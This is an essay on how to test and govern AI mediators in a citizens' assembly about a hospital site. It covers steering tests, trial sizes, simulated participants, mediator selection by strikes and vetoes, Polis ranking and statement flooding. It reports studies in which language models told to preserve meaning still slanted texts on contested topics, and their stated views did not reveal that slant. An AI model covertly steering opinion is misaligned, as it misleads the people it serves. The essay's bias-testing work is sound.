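In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on human-written posts and arguments about 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the original meaning, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the model changed it. The models still shifted the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Asking a model for its opinion was a poor substitute for this test, because its stated views correlated only moderately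 with the bias it introduced (r = 0.41) and were opposite to that bias on atheism.

A slanted text can change people's minds, though it does not always do so. In an experiment with 2,004 people, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that AI summaries on search pages moved readers' attitudes towards the position in the summary, compared with pages without one.

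Tsirtsis and colleagues show with a mathematical model that small slants can also build up over several rounds. Suppose every resident in the hospital assembly starts at 50 on a scale of support for housing from 0 to 100. The mediator moves each text a tenth of the way towards 100, so a view of 50 reads as 55. If residents give 20% weight to their original view and 80% to what they read, their support rises to 54 after one round and 59 after three, then settles at 64. Checking a single draft would miss most of this 14-point rise.

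For the hospital site, the organiser could prepare 50 sets of five opinions, balanced between housing, the park and the clinic, and run each set through the mediator several times because the output varies. People who don't know which model wrote a statement would rate which option it favours. If the mediator is unbiased, swapping "housing" and "clinic" throughout the opinions should also swap the results. The organiser should also include a mediator with a deliberately biased prompt to check that the test can detect bias.

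### A trial with groups

Only a trial with people can show whether the mediator changes decisions. A basic design for the hospital site would be:

- **Inputs:** Every group gets the same question, background material and amount of time. The organiser assigns people to groups, and groups to conditions, at random.
- **Conditions:** Some groups use the planned mediator, some use a version with a different model or prompt, and some have no mediator and read one another's opinions directly. The two mediators differ in only one respect, so that the organiser can tell what caused any difference.
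- **Outcomes:** Before the trial, the organiser publishes the main measure, such as the change in each option's share of private votes. Participation and satisfaction are separate measures.
- **Analysis:** Each group counts as one observation, because its members have influenced one another.

The test needs groups without a mediator because comparing two models cannot reveal a bias that both share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, so two models may well share one.

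### How many groups it takes

Suppose the organiser wants to detect a shift of 5.5 points, the largest that Parisi and colleagues reported. The number of groups needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 20^2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2}{5.5^2} \approx 208$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between groups, which measures how much their results would vary even without a shift. The two $z$ values correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The 20-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the number of groups needed depends heavily on it. A standard deviation of 15 points would require 117 groups per condition, and 10 points would require 52.

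A single assembly is too small in all of these cases. If 10 of its 20 tables used the mediator and 10 did not, and results had a standard deviation of 20 points across tables, the comparison would detect a 5.5-point shift only about 9% of the time. It could reliably detect only shifts of about 25 points or more. Li and colleagues had about 130 groups in each condition and designed their study to detect effects of about 0.30 standard deviations. A 5.5-point shift is slightly smaller, at 0.275 standard deviations.

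Comparing one mediator with no mediator takes 416 groups, or 1,248 people in groups of three. At the $15 an hour that Parisi and colleagues paid, a one-hour session would cost about $18,700 before platform fees. The organiser also has to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. Parisi and colleagues discarded a whole group when one member dropped out, and so lost 21% of their participants in the first part of the experiment and 15% in the second.

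Few cities will pay for such a trial alone, but several could share one if they use the same mediator and ask similar questions. They could also pool results from real events. If each assembly had 20 tables and randomly left half of them without a mediator, 21 assemblies would provide 210 tables in each condition.

Within a single assembly, the organiser can still watch for large problems. Private votes before and after each session will show whether the tables with a mediator are moving differently from the others. Staff can also check whether the mediator makes proposals that no resident made, or keeps repeating one resident's suggestion. These checks may catch a serious fault in time to stop the mediator, but finding nothing is weak evidence that it is neutral.

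### Replaying discussions with simulated participants

Language models could play the participants instead. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, propose simulated discussions as inexpensive pilot experiments. An organiser could give each simulated participant an opinion from an earlier assembly, then run the discussion again with different mediators.

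Simulated groups may not behave like human ones. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used a language model to replay 100 recorded discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with a real participant's answer. Shao ran the same model in ordinary chat and extended reasoning modes.

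Measuring consensus fairly was hard because about a fifth of the real participants never wrote anything, while the simulated ones almost always did. In the 45 groups where every person wrote something, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. A second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 points. Shao added both comparisons after seeing the data, but the planned comparison of all 100 groups had shown even larger gaps.

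The simulated groups often agreed on wrong answers. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, 98.7% of the groups in reasoning mode still reached full agreement, but 74% of all groups in that mode agreed on a wrong answer.

An organiser cannot correct for this by subtracting 34 or 44 points. In a follow-up with five groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated participants converged less than the real ones. The hospital question is more like the ethics discussion than the logic puzzle because it has no correct answer, but five groups are too few to tell whether simulated participants would converge more or less than real ones on it.

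In Shao's study, full agreement in chat mode rose from 31% to 87% when the simulated participants could see one another's messages. Shao did not test mediators, but if simulated participants respond as strongly to a mediator, a replay could exaggerate its influence. Replays are still useful for finding obvious faults, such as miscounted votes or dropped options, and for deciding which prompts to test on people, but they cannot show that a mediator is neutral.

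### What counts as a pass

A small trial will usually find no significant shift, even if the mediator causes one, so the lack of a significant result should not count as a pass. The organiser should instead set a tolerance, such as five points in either direction, and pass the mediator only if the whole confidence interval for each option falls inside it. An estimated shift of −1 with an interval from −4 to 2 passes, but the same estimate with an interval from −8 to 6 is inconclusive. If the interval lies entirely outside the tolerance, the mediator fails.

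*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar three-way verdict. It measures how often a model chooses a safe option when it is described as lives saved and when it is described as lives lost, and checks whether the two rates differ by less than 10 points. When models could read extra information before choosing, the difference was within this threshold for 2 of 18 combinations of model and information limit, not within it for 10, and inconclusive for 6.

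Showing that a mediator's effect is within a set tolerance takes more groups than detecting a shift of similar size. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the tolerance is five, an organiser needs about 275 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of passing a perfectly neutral mediator, using the usual 90% confidence interval. A tolerance of 10 points requires 69, so whoever pays for the trial has a reason to prefer a looser standard. The tolerance can also change the result. When Shao tested whether discussion made simulated groups worse more often than human ones, the chat-mode result showed equivalence within five points but was inconclusive within three.

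*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines neutrality differently, as high and balanced approval from people on opposing sides. In a study with 7,434 participants, Stray found that AI responses could achieve this on all 20 issues tested. This is a useful standard for the wording of a summary. But people on both sides can approve of a text that still moves the decision, so an organiser should also use the test for steering.

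A mediator might also shift a decision for a good reason, such as by encouraging a quiet resident to share something important, much as facilitation improved accuracy in the hiring experiment. When a decision has no correct answer, it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether a shift came from this kind of help or from bias. A mediator that exceeds the tolerance should therefore not be used until someone has read the transcripts and found out why.

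A small panel of residents, drawn by lot and advised by a statistician, should set the tolerance and publish it before the trial begins. The company that supplies the mediator and the council that commissions the assembly should not set it, since both have an interest in the result. The panel should base the figure on how close the decision might be. If housing wins by 54 votes to 46, a five-point shift could have produced that result, so the assembly's rules should require a second vote without the mediator whenever the winning margin is that small. A pass applies only to the model version and prompt used in the trial, so changing either requires a new trial.

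## Letting participants choose, strike or veto the mediator

Some residents may not want a mediator even if it passes a steering test. They may distrust the company that built it, or object to software writing the assembly's statements at all. Choosing the mediator gives participants a say over its purpose, which a test of its outputs cannot give them. But they should decide whether to have a mediator before they compare the options.

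### Whether to use an AI mediator at all

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine is built on a narrow idea of democracy that overemphasises agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions without ever answering one another.

The objection to agreement is that it becomes the test of success, because the machine's job is to produce a text that the group endorses. As Palomo Hernández reads Habermas, people who deliberate have to be open to agreeing, but their discussion can be worthwhile even if they never agree. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in 2022. Volpe's objection is similar. On this view, a group that finds its positions irreconcilable has learned something true about itself, and a mediator trained to raise endorsement is likely to obscure it.

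Palomo Hernández adds that participants should be able to contest the procedure as well as the result, and that the machine sidelines the parties, unions and associations that connect a small assembly to the wider public.

The central point of this critique holds, because nothing in the mediator's training favoured acknowledging an impasse. But parts of the critique go too far. The complaint that the mediator maximises average satisfaction fits a 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings. A group statement can also record a disagreement.

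Human facilitators also have ideas about deliberation. A city usually hires them to get an assembly to produce recommendations, and they decide whose remarks to summarise and when to move on. Palomo Hernández concedes that many of his criticisms also apply to other organised forms of deliberation, though he thinks AI reproduces or worsens the problems.

The reply defeats the claim that only AI has such assumptions, but it overlooks a difference in scale. Suppose 20 facilitators each push their own table about five points in a random direction. Most of the pushes cancel out, and the assembly as a whole moves by only about one point ($5/\sqrt{20} \approx 1.1$). One model that pushes all 20 tables five points the same way moves the assembly by five. (Facilitators who trained at the same firm may share a leaning, so the human figure is probably too low.)

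The list participants choose from should include "no AI mediator", because a resident who rejects agreement-seeking software gains nothing from choosing between versions of it. It should also include mediators with different aims, such as one that drafts a joint statement and one that sets out the best case for each option.

No bloc should be able to strike the option of having no AI mediator. Arbitration, in which two sides ask a neutral person to settle their dispute outside court, offers a precedent. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The software drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it. According to AAA-ICDR (2025), participation is voluntary, and parties that opt out keep the traditional process.

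This is also the closest thing to a real case of participants choosing an AI mediator or arbitrator. The parties accept or reject a single system, and the announcement mentions no decided case. We found no documented example of participants choosing between several AI systems.

An assembly could hold a final vote between the surviving mediator and "no AI mediator", and require the mediator to win a majority in every bloc. This is as close as a large group can get to the consent of all parties. "No AI mediator" has an advantage because it comes last and only has to win once, which seems reasonable when the alternative is to give discretion to software. But 17 people in a bloc of 33 could reject the mediator for the whole assembly. Letting only the objectors sit at tables without AI would avoid this, but it would put like-minded people together.

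The human option has to be workable as well. The city can't afford 20 facilitators, so each table would need something like a volunteer chair, a printed timetable and time to read one another's opinions. If refusing the AI meant having no help at all, residents would accept almost any mediator. Even in arbitration, a party that refuses the AI may give up savings. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA's own early tests suggest savings of 35 to 45% on traditional documents-only cases.

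### Three ways to choose from a list

Arbitration has the longest history of letting opponents agree on a neutral person. Bloom and Cavanagh (1986) described its three most common selection methods as alternating strikes, a combination of striking and ranking, and a rotating panel. Economists later proposed a method called shortlisting.

With **alternating strikes**, two sides take turns crossing a name off the list, and the last name left gets the job.

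With **strike-and-rank**, each side privately strikes some names and ranks the rest. The appointment goes to the candidate with the best combined ranking among those nobody struck. The AAA generally uses a form of this when the parties have not appointed anyone or agreed on another method. Under one version of its rules, it sends both sides the same five names, and each may strike two.

With **shortlisting**, one side picks a majority of the names, such as three out of five, and the other side chooses from those. A coin toss decides who goes first.

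Suppose one side ranks five mediators A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them in reverse order. Each side has two strikes, so the first removes D and E, the second removes A and B, and the middle candidate, C, remains. Shortlisting also leads to C. The first side can offer A, B and C, and the second will choose C because it prefers C to A and B.

The methods differ when the two sides partly agree. Suppose one side ranks the mediators A, B, C, D, E and the other B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest under strike-and-rank, they strike D and E, and a lottery decides between A and B. But the first side could strike B instead of D and, if the second stays honest, get A for certain. The second side could strike A for the same reason. If both do this, they get C, which both like less than A or B.

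de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, set two standards for a good outcome. There should be no other candidate that both sides prefer, and neither side should get someone below the middle of its own ranking. They proved that no method in which the sides move simultaneously can guarantee both standards when people act strategically. Shortlisting can, if both sides look one step ahead. In the example, the first side would offer A, D and E, and the second would take A.

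They then tested strike-and-rank and shortlisting on 158 students in New York, who played 40 rounds each. Each of the five candidates was worth between nothing and a dollar to each player, and paired players knew each other's values. An earlier version of the paper, by de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2012), also covered alternating strikes. The table shows the share of outcomes that failed at least one of the two standards.

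| How the two sides ranked five candidates | Strike-and-rank | Alternating strikes | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposite | 27% | 16% | 18% |
| Same top two, in reverse order | 9% | 17% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with the same second choice | 12% | 4% | 11% |
| Mixed | 21% | 17% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better than strike-and-rank in every row, though the difference in the third row could easily be chance. Neither strike-and-rank nor alternating strikes was consistently better than the other.

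Under strike-and-rank, only 26 to 50% of players were honest, depending on how the players' rankings compared. When the rankings were opposite, practice cut failures from 41% in early rounds to 11% in late ones, but it did not help in the other cases. The students had become better at strategy, which was part of the problem.

Shortlisting doesn't remove strategy either, since the first side does best by padding its list with names the other side dislikes, but it mostly makes strategy harmless. Its weakness was that players could resent a greedy list. On the third row, some players whose list left off the obvious compromise picked a candidate that was bad for both sides. Some first movers seem to have expected this, because 42% of first movers included the compromise when they could have left it out.

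Strike-and-rank may well work better in an assembly than in the laboratory. De Clippel and colleagues report an unpublished result by Bloom and Cavanagh that honest striking is an equilibrium when each side knows nothing about how the other ranks the candidates. Residents who have just met and have never heard of the mediators are closer to that position than laboratory subjects. Organised campaigns that share information beforehand are not, so all blocs should submit their strikes at the same time and before any public discussion of the candidates.

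### How many candidates the list needs

The hospital assembly has three blocs, and the theory behind shortlisting covers only two sides. Strike-and-rank extends easily. If each of $k$ blocs has $s$ strikes, they can remove at most $ks$ candidates, so a list that always leaves somebody needs

$$n = ks + 1$$

candidates. Two sides with two strikes each need five, as in the AAA's rule. Three blocs with two strikes each need seven.

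The protection weakens as the number of blocs, $k$, grows. A bloc can rule out only its $s$ least favourite candidates, so the winner might be as low as number $(k-1)s+1$ in its ranking. With two blocs and five candidates, that is third place, the middle of the ranking. With three blocs and seven candidates, it is fifth, and the winner could be every bloc's fifth choice if the six strikes all fall on different candidates.

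Strikes often overlap, which leaves more than one candidate to choose from by ranking. In 750 public-sector disputes in New Jersey, employers and unions each struck three of seven arbitrators. De Clippel and colleagues found that the two sides struck at least one of the same names in 87% of cases. Two sides striking at random would overlap in 89%, so knowing whom the union struck revealed almost nothing about whom the employer struck. Blocs that disagree about the hospital site may likewise disagree little about mediators.

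Longer lists cost more to test. Under the earlier assumptions for a group trial (208 groups of three per condition at $15 a person), testing seven mediators and one shared condition without AI would cost about $75,000 before platform fees. Testing four mediators and the same shared condition would cost about $47,000. Giving each bloc one strike instead of two is the easiest way to save money, since three blocs then need only four candidates.

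Whoever compiles the list also has power over the result. Anbarci (2006), in *Finite Alternating-Move Arbitration Schemes and the Equal Area Solution*, found that adding "bad" candidates can change who wins under alternating strikes. For example, if one side ranks three mediators A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, then B wins whoever goes first. Now add X and Y, which both sides like less than A or B:

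- The first side's ranking is A, B, X, Y, C.
- The second side's ranking is C, B, A, X, Y.

If the first side starts, it can strike B, the compromise. The second side knows that the first will strike C next, so the best it can still get is A, the first side's favourite. The first side can get this result because the list includes two candidates that neither side wanted.

This trick depends on taking turns, but padding the list with hopeless candidates can weaken any method, because any strike used on them is wasted. The council and the suppliers should therefore not compile the list. The panel of residents that sets the steering tolerance could do it. Each bloc could nominate one candidate, and only mediators that have passed the test would be eligible.

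### Why an AI mediator is harder to choose than an arbitrator

A list of seven mediators may not offer seven independent choices, because several suppliers could build on the same underlying model and change little except the prompt and the branding. If four of the seven use one model, a bloc that distrusts it can strike two of them and still face the other two. Biases are often similar across model families, so even mediators built on different models may not offer much of a choice.

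A simple rule is to let one strike remove every mediator built on the same model. The formula then applies to model families instead of products, so three blocs with one strike each need four families. An organiser who can find only three should drop the strikes and hold a vote, because offering a short list is better than misleading participants about how much choice they have.

Residents also can't judge a model from its name, whereas parties in arbitration receive the candidates' résumés and often know how they have ruled before. The best substitute for that information is a sample of the mediator's work. The AAA has developed a simulator that produces non-binding decisions using the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator, and Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, suggests that parties use it to try out their case files.

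For the hospital assembly, the organiser could give every candidate mediator the same set of opinions on a minor question, such as library opening hours, and show residents the resulting statements without the suppliers' names. If each statement is as long as the Habermas Machine's, seven of them would total about 880 words and take a few minutes to read. Residents might still choose the most fluent mediator over the fairest one, so they need to see the steering results alongside the samples.

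The developer can also change a model after the assembly has chosen it, leaving residents with a mediator they never picked. The choice should therefore lapse if the version or the prompt changes, as should a pass in the steering test. If the organiser can run its own copy of the model, it can keep the version fixed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the contract has to require advance notice of changes. A reserve mediator also helps, and guaranteeing one takes $ks + 2$ candidates, or eight for three blocs with two strikes each.

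The hardest problem may be deciding who gets to strike a mediator. A legal dispute has two sides, but people in an assembly just have opinions, which the discussion is meant to let them change. If the organiser sorts residents into housing, park and clinic blocs, it has already decided what the disagreement is about. Housing supporters could also double their strikes, without adding members, by splitting into "social housing" and "private housing" blocs.

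Requiring signatures solves most of this. If a bloc needs 33 signatures and each person can sign only once, 100 residents can form at most three blocs, and splitting a bloc gains nothing. But a minority of 20 gets no strike. Lowering the threshold to 20 would allow up to five blocs, which would need a list of six candidates if each bloc had one strike. Three blocs with two strikes each would need seven. The lower threshold is probably better because it shortens the list and protects smaller groups, unless people have strong reasons to reject more than one candidate.

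### What candidates should disclose

Arbitrators have to reveal their connections to a case. AAA's *Arbitrator Select List Appointment Form* asks the parties to name everyone with an interest, including witnesses, consultants and related companies, so that candidates can check for conflicts. The supplier of an AI mediator should likewise check for connections to the people and firms that might profit from the hospital site.

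Consent also depends on knowing what the software does. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er calls for non-waivable disclosure of the extent of the AI's involvement and the data behind it. Some of this is already public for the AAA's system. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. But a builder in a dispute with a client could not tell from those facts alone which of them the system tends to favour.

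For each candidate, residents should receive one page, in the same format, that covers:

- who built it, who supplies it and who pays them, with any link to the council or to firms interested in the site;
- the underlying model, its exact version and who is able to change it;
- what its training and instructions reward, in plain words, such as "statements that most of the group will accept";
- every steering test it has taken, including any that it failed;
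- previous work for the same council.

A supplier that refuses to answer should not be on the list. Otherwise, a bloc would have to use a strike on a candidate simply because the bloc knew nothing about it.

### Removing a mediator partway through

Some faults appear only in use, so participants need a way to remove a mediator after the assembly has started. But a bloc could use this veto to control the agenda, by rejecting mediators in the hope of getting drafts it prefers. Suppose each new mediator has a one-in-three chance of producing drafts that favour housing. If the housing bloc can reject one mediator after seeing the drafts, its chance of getting such drafts rises to 56%, and with two rejections it rises to 70%.

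The solution is to separate vetoes without reasons from vetoes with reasons. Each bloc could have one veto that needs no explanation, which it must use after a practice question and before the mediator drafts anything about the hospital. At that stage residents have seen how the mediator behaves but can't know whom its drafts will help. Once drafting starts, a veto should require a specific fault, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, a change of version, or a statement that keeps attributing a view to someone who has already corrected it. A few residents drawn by lot from outside the complaining bloc could rule on the complaint within ten minutes.

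Arbitration shows how a right to reject candidates can cause delay. With the AAA's AI arbitrator, either party can reject the human who supervises the case. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the software then picks another, and this repeats until the parties agree. A party that gains from delay therefore has a reason to keep rejecting candidates. The AAA's five-name rule is stricter. The parties have seven days to return the list, and if the list doesn't produce an arbitrator, the AAA can appoint one without sending a second list. When the AAA provides only the selection service, it charges $750 for a list of five and keeps the fee even if the parties strike every name.

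An assembly can copy the deadline and the automatic replacement. A successful veto should bring in the reserve mediator immediately, with the residents' original opinions as its input, and the closing time should stay the same. If the residents veto the reserve too, the tables continue without AI. If each veto takes 15 minutes, about the length of one Habermas Machine session, three vetoes would take 45 minutes at most. These rules matter most when one bloc would be happy with no decision. If the site stays as it is whenever the assembly runs out of time, residents who like it that way could otherwise win by vetoing mediators until the weekend is over.

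## Letting participants control the issue list

Residents who choose their mediator may still not get to choose the questions. If Saturday's agenda reads "How many homes?" and then "What kind of homes?", supporters of the clinic have no chance to vote for it. An issue list is the written list of questions the group will decide, together with the rule for adding, merging and ranking them. Online consultations have let the public write the entries for more than a decade, but the public has gained control over the rule much more slowly.

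### How Polis ranks what people write

Polis is an open-source web application that collects opinions from large groups. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain how it works in *Polis* (2021). An organiser posts a prompt, and participants respond with short statements, ideally of one idea each. Others see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so anyone who objects to one has to write another, which makes it harder for one person to take the conversation off topic.

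The software groups participants by how they voted and does not use the text of the statements. It stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, fills each missing vote with that statement's average, and drops people who voted fewer than seven times. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, then turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into two to five opinion groups.

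Polis can then rank statements by how well they do across the groups. Small and colleagues call the measure group-aware consensus, and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it group-informed consensus. For a statement $c$, the score is

$$C(c) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(c) + 1}{N_g(c) + 2}$$

where $A_g(c)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agree and $N_g(c)$ is the number in that group who voted on it. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

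Suppose all 100 residents vote, and the software divides them into groups of 80 and 20. "Build as many homes as the site can hold" gets 70 votes in the large group and 4 in the small one, so it scores 71/82 × 5/22, or about 0.20. "Keep some health care on the site" gets 50 and 14, so it scores 51/82 × 15/22, or about 0.42. The second statement ranks far higher, even though it has 64 supporters and the first has 74. Because the score multiplies the two groups' results, strong support in one group does little to make up for rejection in the other.

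The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but they also give a statement that nobody has voted on a score of ½ × ½ = 0.25, which puts it above the statement about homes. Organisers who rank by this score therefore need to require a minimum number of votes in each group.

### Who asked the question in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, an open consultation process that Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, in *vTaiwan*, date to 2014. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, run it. In 2015 it took up UberX, which let drivers carry paying passengers in private cars. By Small and colleagues' count, close to 2,000 people took part and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. (Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives more than 4,500 participants and 145 opinions, and it is unclear why the figures differ.)

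The voters split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both wanted UberX drivers to carry liability insurance. How much the groups agreed depended a good deal on wording. Opponents of Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute a milder one that taxi services could improve. If nobody had submitted the milder statement, taxi quality would have looked like a purely divisive subject.

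The participants wrote the statements, but the government had more say over the topic. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, vTaiwan took the case at the request of several government services, g0v's facilitators helped to define the topic, and the government can refuse to discuss an issue there. *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), a web page that reproduces the original poll, shows that the poll asked whether UberX, which it described as an innovative service offering new choices, had to obey the same laws as taxis and car-hire firms. The question was yes-or-no and favoured UberX in its wording, and Small and colleagues advise against both binary and leading prompts. The organisers also announced that they would ask the transport ministry to respond and then decide whether to open the next stage.

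Other topics followed a similar pattern. Before an online conference in March, vTaiwan (2015) announced that the two subjects would be closed corporations and the taxation of online transactions. The supervising ministry supplied the briefing, and participants could post comments for possible inclusion in the discussion.

The list was not binding either. Many of the proposals from the UberX consultation became law, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung. But Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reports that in December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed passenger services to T$25 million. Fines had previously ranged from T$50,000 to T$150,000. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck writes that vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of national legislation, but quotes one of its creators as saying that it had handled no major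 decision since 2018 because legislators were free to ignore it.

Small and colleagues write that Polis aims to move agenda-setting power from the people who run a conversation to those who take part in it. The UberX evidence suggests that participants gained the power to say what mattered about Uber, while the organizers still chose Uber as the subject and decided when to end the conversation.

### Three rules, three winners

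Even a list that participants write themselves has to be ranked somehow, and the ranking rule can decide what comes first. Add a third statement to the earlier two, and compare three ways of ranking them:

| Statement | Support in group of 80 | Support in group of 20 | Total supporters | Polis score | Support in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build as many homes as the site can hold | 70 | 4 | **74** | 0.20 | 20% |
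| Keep some health care on the site | 50 | 14 | 64 | 0.42 | **62.5%** |
| Open the grounds to the public now | 61 | 12 | 73 | **0.45** | 60% |

Homes come first if issues are ranked by number of supporters, the grounds come first by Polis score, and health care comes first if each issue is ranked by its support in whichever group favours it less. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses this last rule. Because there is room for only one issue on Saturday morning, whoever chooses the ranking rule decides which issue is discussed, without changing any votes or statements.

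How the groups are defined matters as much as the formula. If the software had split the 80 into two groups of 40, with 40 of the health care supporters in one and 10 in the other, the Polis score of their statement would have dropped from 0.42 to 0.17. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* groups people by age, gender, religion, race and political party instead of using clusters, but then the organiser chooses which of these count.

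Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared such rules in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, using data from Remesh, a platform where each participant writes an opinion and votes on a few others. A model predicts the missing votes, much as the Habermas Machine predicts rankings. Remesh then picks the opinions that win support across groups that usually disagree, which is called bridging. Konya and colleagues (2025) described a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used a rule of this kind.

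The data came from Americans discussing protest. On one question, 307 people gave 306 distinct opinions, so the list had to be shortened by some rule. On the more divisive questions, picking the opinions with the most approvals left about as many people without an opinion they approved of as picking at random did, and sometimes more. Bridging did better. Rules that guarantee places to large enough minorities generally did best when the list was very short, and a rule that maximised variety covered the widest range of views. No rule was best on every measure. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the predicted votes, but Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly where every vote was real.

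*UberX 自用車載客* lets visitors re-select the UberX statements under several rules, including approval voting and two rules designed for proportional representation. The top statements change with the rule.

No ranking rule is neutral, so the assembly should choose the rule and define the groups when it adopts its other rules, before anyone submits a statement. Publishing a second list, ranked under a different rule, takes little extra work and lets residents see which issues made the first list only because of the rule used.

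### Collecting the statements

For the hospital site, the prompt should be as open as "What should the city do with the hospital site?" Each resident then writes up to two statements, which nobody else sees until submission closes.

This differs from Polis, where people arrive over days or weeks and the first ones need something to vote on. Organisers there can "seed" the conversation with their own statements, which Small and colleagues say also helps set its tone. Seeds get a head start and may look like participants' own statements. It is a warning sign if the organiser's statements make up a larger share of the final list than of the submissions. Seeds are unnecessary when everyone writes at once, but an open consultation that needs them should label them and drop them from the ranking unless a participant adopts them.

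Writing before voting also deals with the advantage of early statements. Polis tries to correct for this by showing new statements more often. The chance that a statement appears next is proportional to

$$\left[P_{a}\,(1-P_{p})\,(1+E)\,\left(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where $P_a$ and $P_p$ are the estimated probabilities of an agree and a pass, $E$ measures how far the statement separates people on the map, and $N$ is its number of votes so far. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in. But $P_a$ works the other way. If the first five voters all reject a statement, it becomes 36 times less likely to appear next than one that they all accept, other things being equal. Five people can come close to burying an issue. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements still collect more votes despite the correction. The sign to look for is a vote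 count that falls steadily with the time of submission.

People who vote early also miss reasons added later. In simulations in *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026), the share of available reasons that a voter saw differed by about 21 percentage points between voters in the same run, five times as much as it differed between runs.

When submissions close first, residents can't build on one another's ideas. A second, shorter round of writing after everyone has read the list restores most of that opportunity.

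Flooding is mainly a danger for open consultations. A campaign can use a language model to write hundreds of differently worded versions of one demand. If a site displays statements at random and 40 paraphrases join 60 genuine statements, the campaign gets 40% of the display. In Polis, flooding can also shape the opinion groups. If each participant votes much the same way on 40 statements about parking, those statements add 40 similar columns to the vote table. Views on parking may then define the groups, which determine every other statement's score.

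Deleting copies above some level of similarity doesn't work well, because paraphrases shade gradually into distinct arguments. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) propose that similar statements share their visibility, at every level of similarity at once. They prove that a campaign's gain then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of copies. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the limit includes a term that grows with the square of the number of genuine statements. With 60 genuine statements and every level of similarity weighted equally, the limit drops below 100% of the display only if the copies are closer together than about 1/7,200 of the distance at which the rule stops treating statements as related. The method may do better in practice, but the proof doesn't show it.

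Syed and colleagues simulated a flood of statements that all gave the same reason, and the share of reasons that voters saw fell from 0.81 to 0.34. A rule that considered how many different authors were behind the endorsing links helped modestly, and the share fell to 0.44 instead. Counting rules offer no sure protection either. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) finds that rules immune to exact copies can fail when the copies are approximate.

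An assembly knows who its members are, so it can prevent a flood of AI-written statements much more simply, by limiting how many each member submits. With 100 members and a limit of two statements each, it would receive at most 200.

Deleting items is the least noticeable way to control a list. In the UberX case, moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered, leaving 98 of the nearly 200. These removals may all have been fair, but Small and colleagues concede that the platform depends on benevolent moderators. Governments can also delete whole subjects. Taipei Times (2024) reports that an environmental lawyers' group accused Taiwan's environment ministry of removing mountain disaster prevention, conservation on land and marine conservation from a consultation that the law requires every four years.

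The safeguard is to publish every deleted statement, except abuse and private information, with the reason for its deletion, and to restore it if it gets ten signatures. If the deleted statements lean towards one side much more than the surviving ones do, someone should check the moderators' reasons. An organiser who controls the server could also hide a statement without deleting it. Syed and colleagues suggest running the selection rule on DirectDemocracyP2P, an open-source platform on which each participant holds a copy of the data. For 100 people in a hall, handing out a printed list of all submissions serves the same purpose.

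### Merging statements without losing issues

Two hundred statements will contain many repeats, and the mediator can save hours of work by merging them. But merging can also erase an issue. If a resident asks for sheltered flats with a nurse on site, and the mediator merges her statement with "build affordable flats", the request for a nurse is lost even though nobody deleted it.

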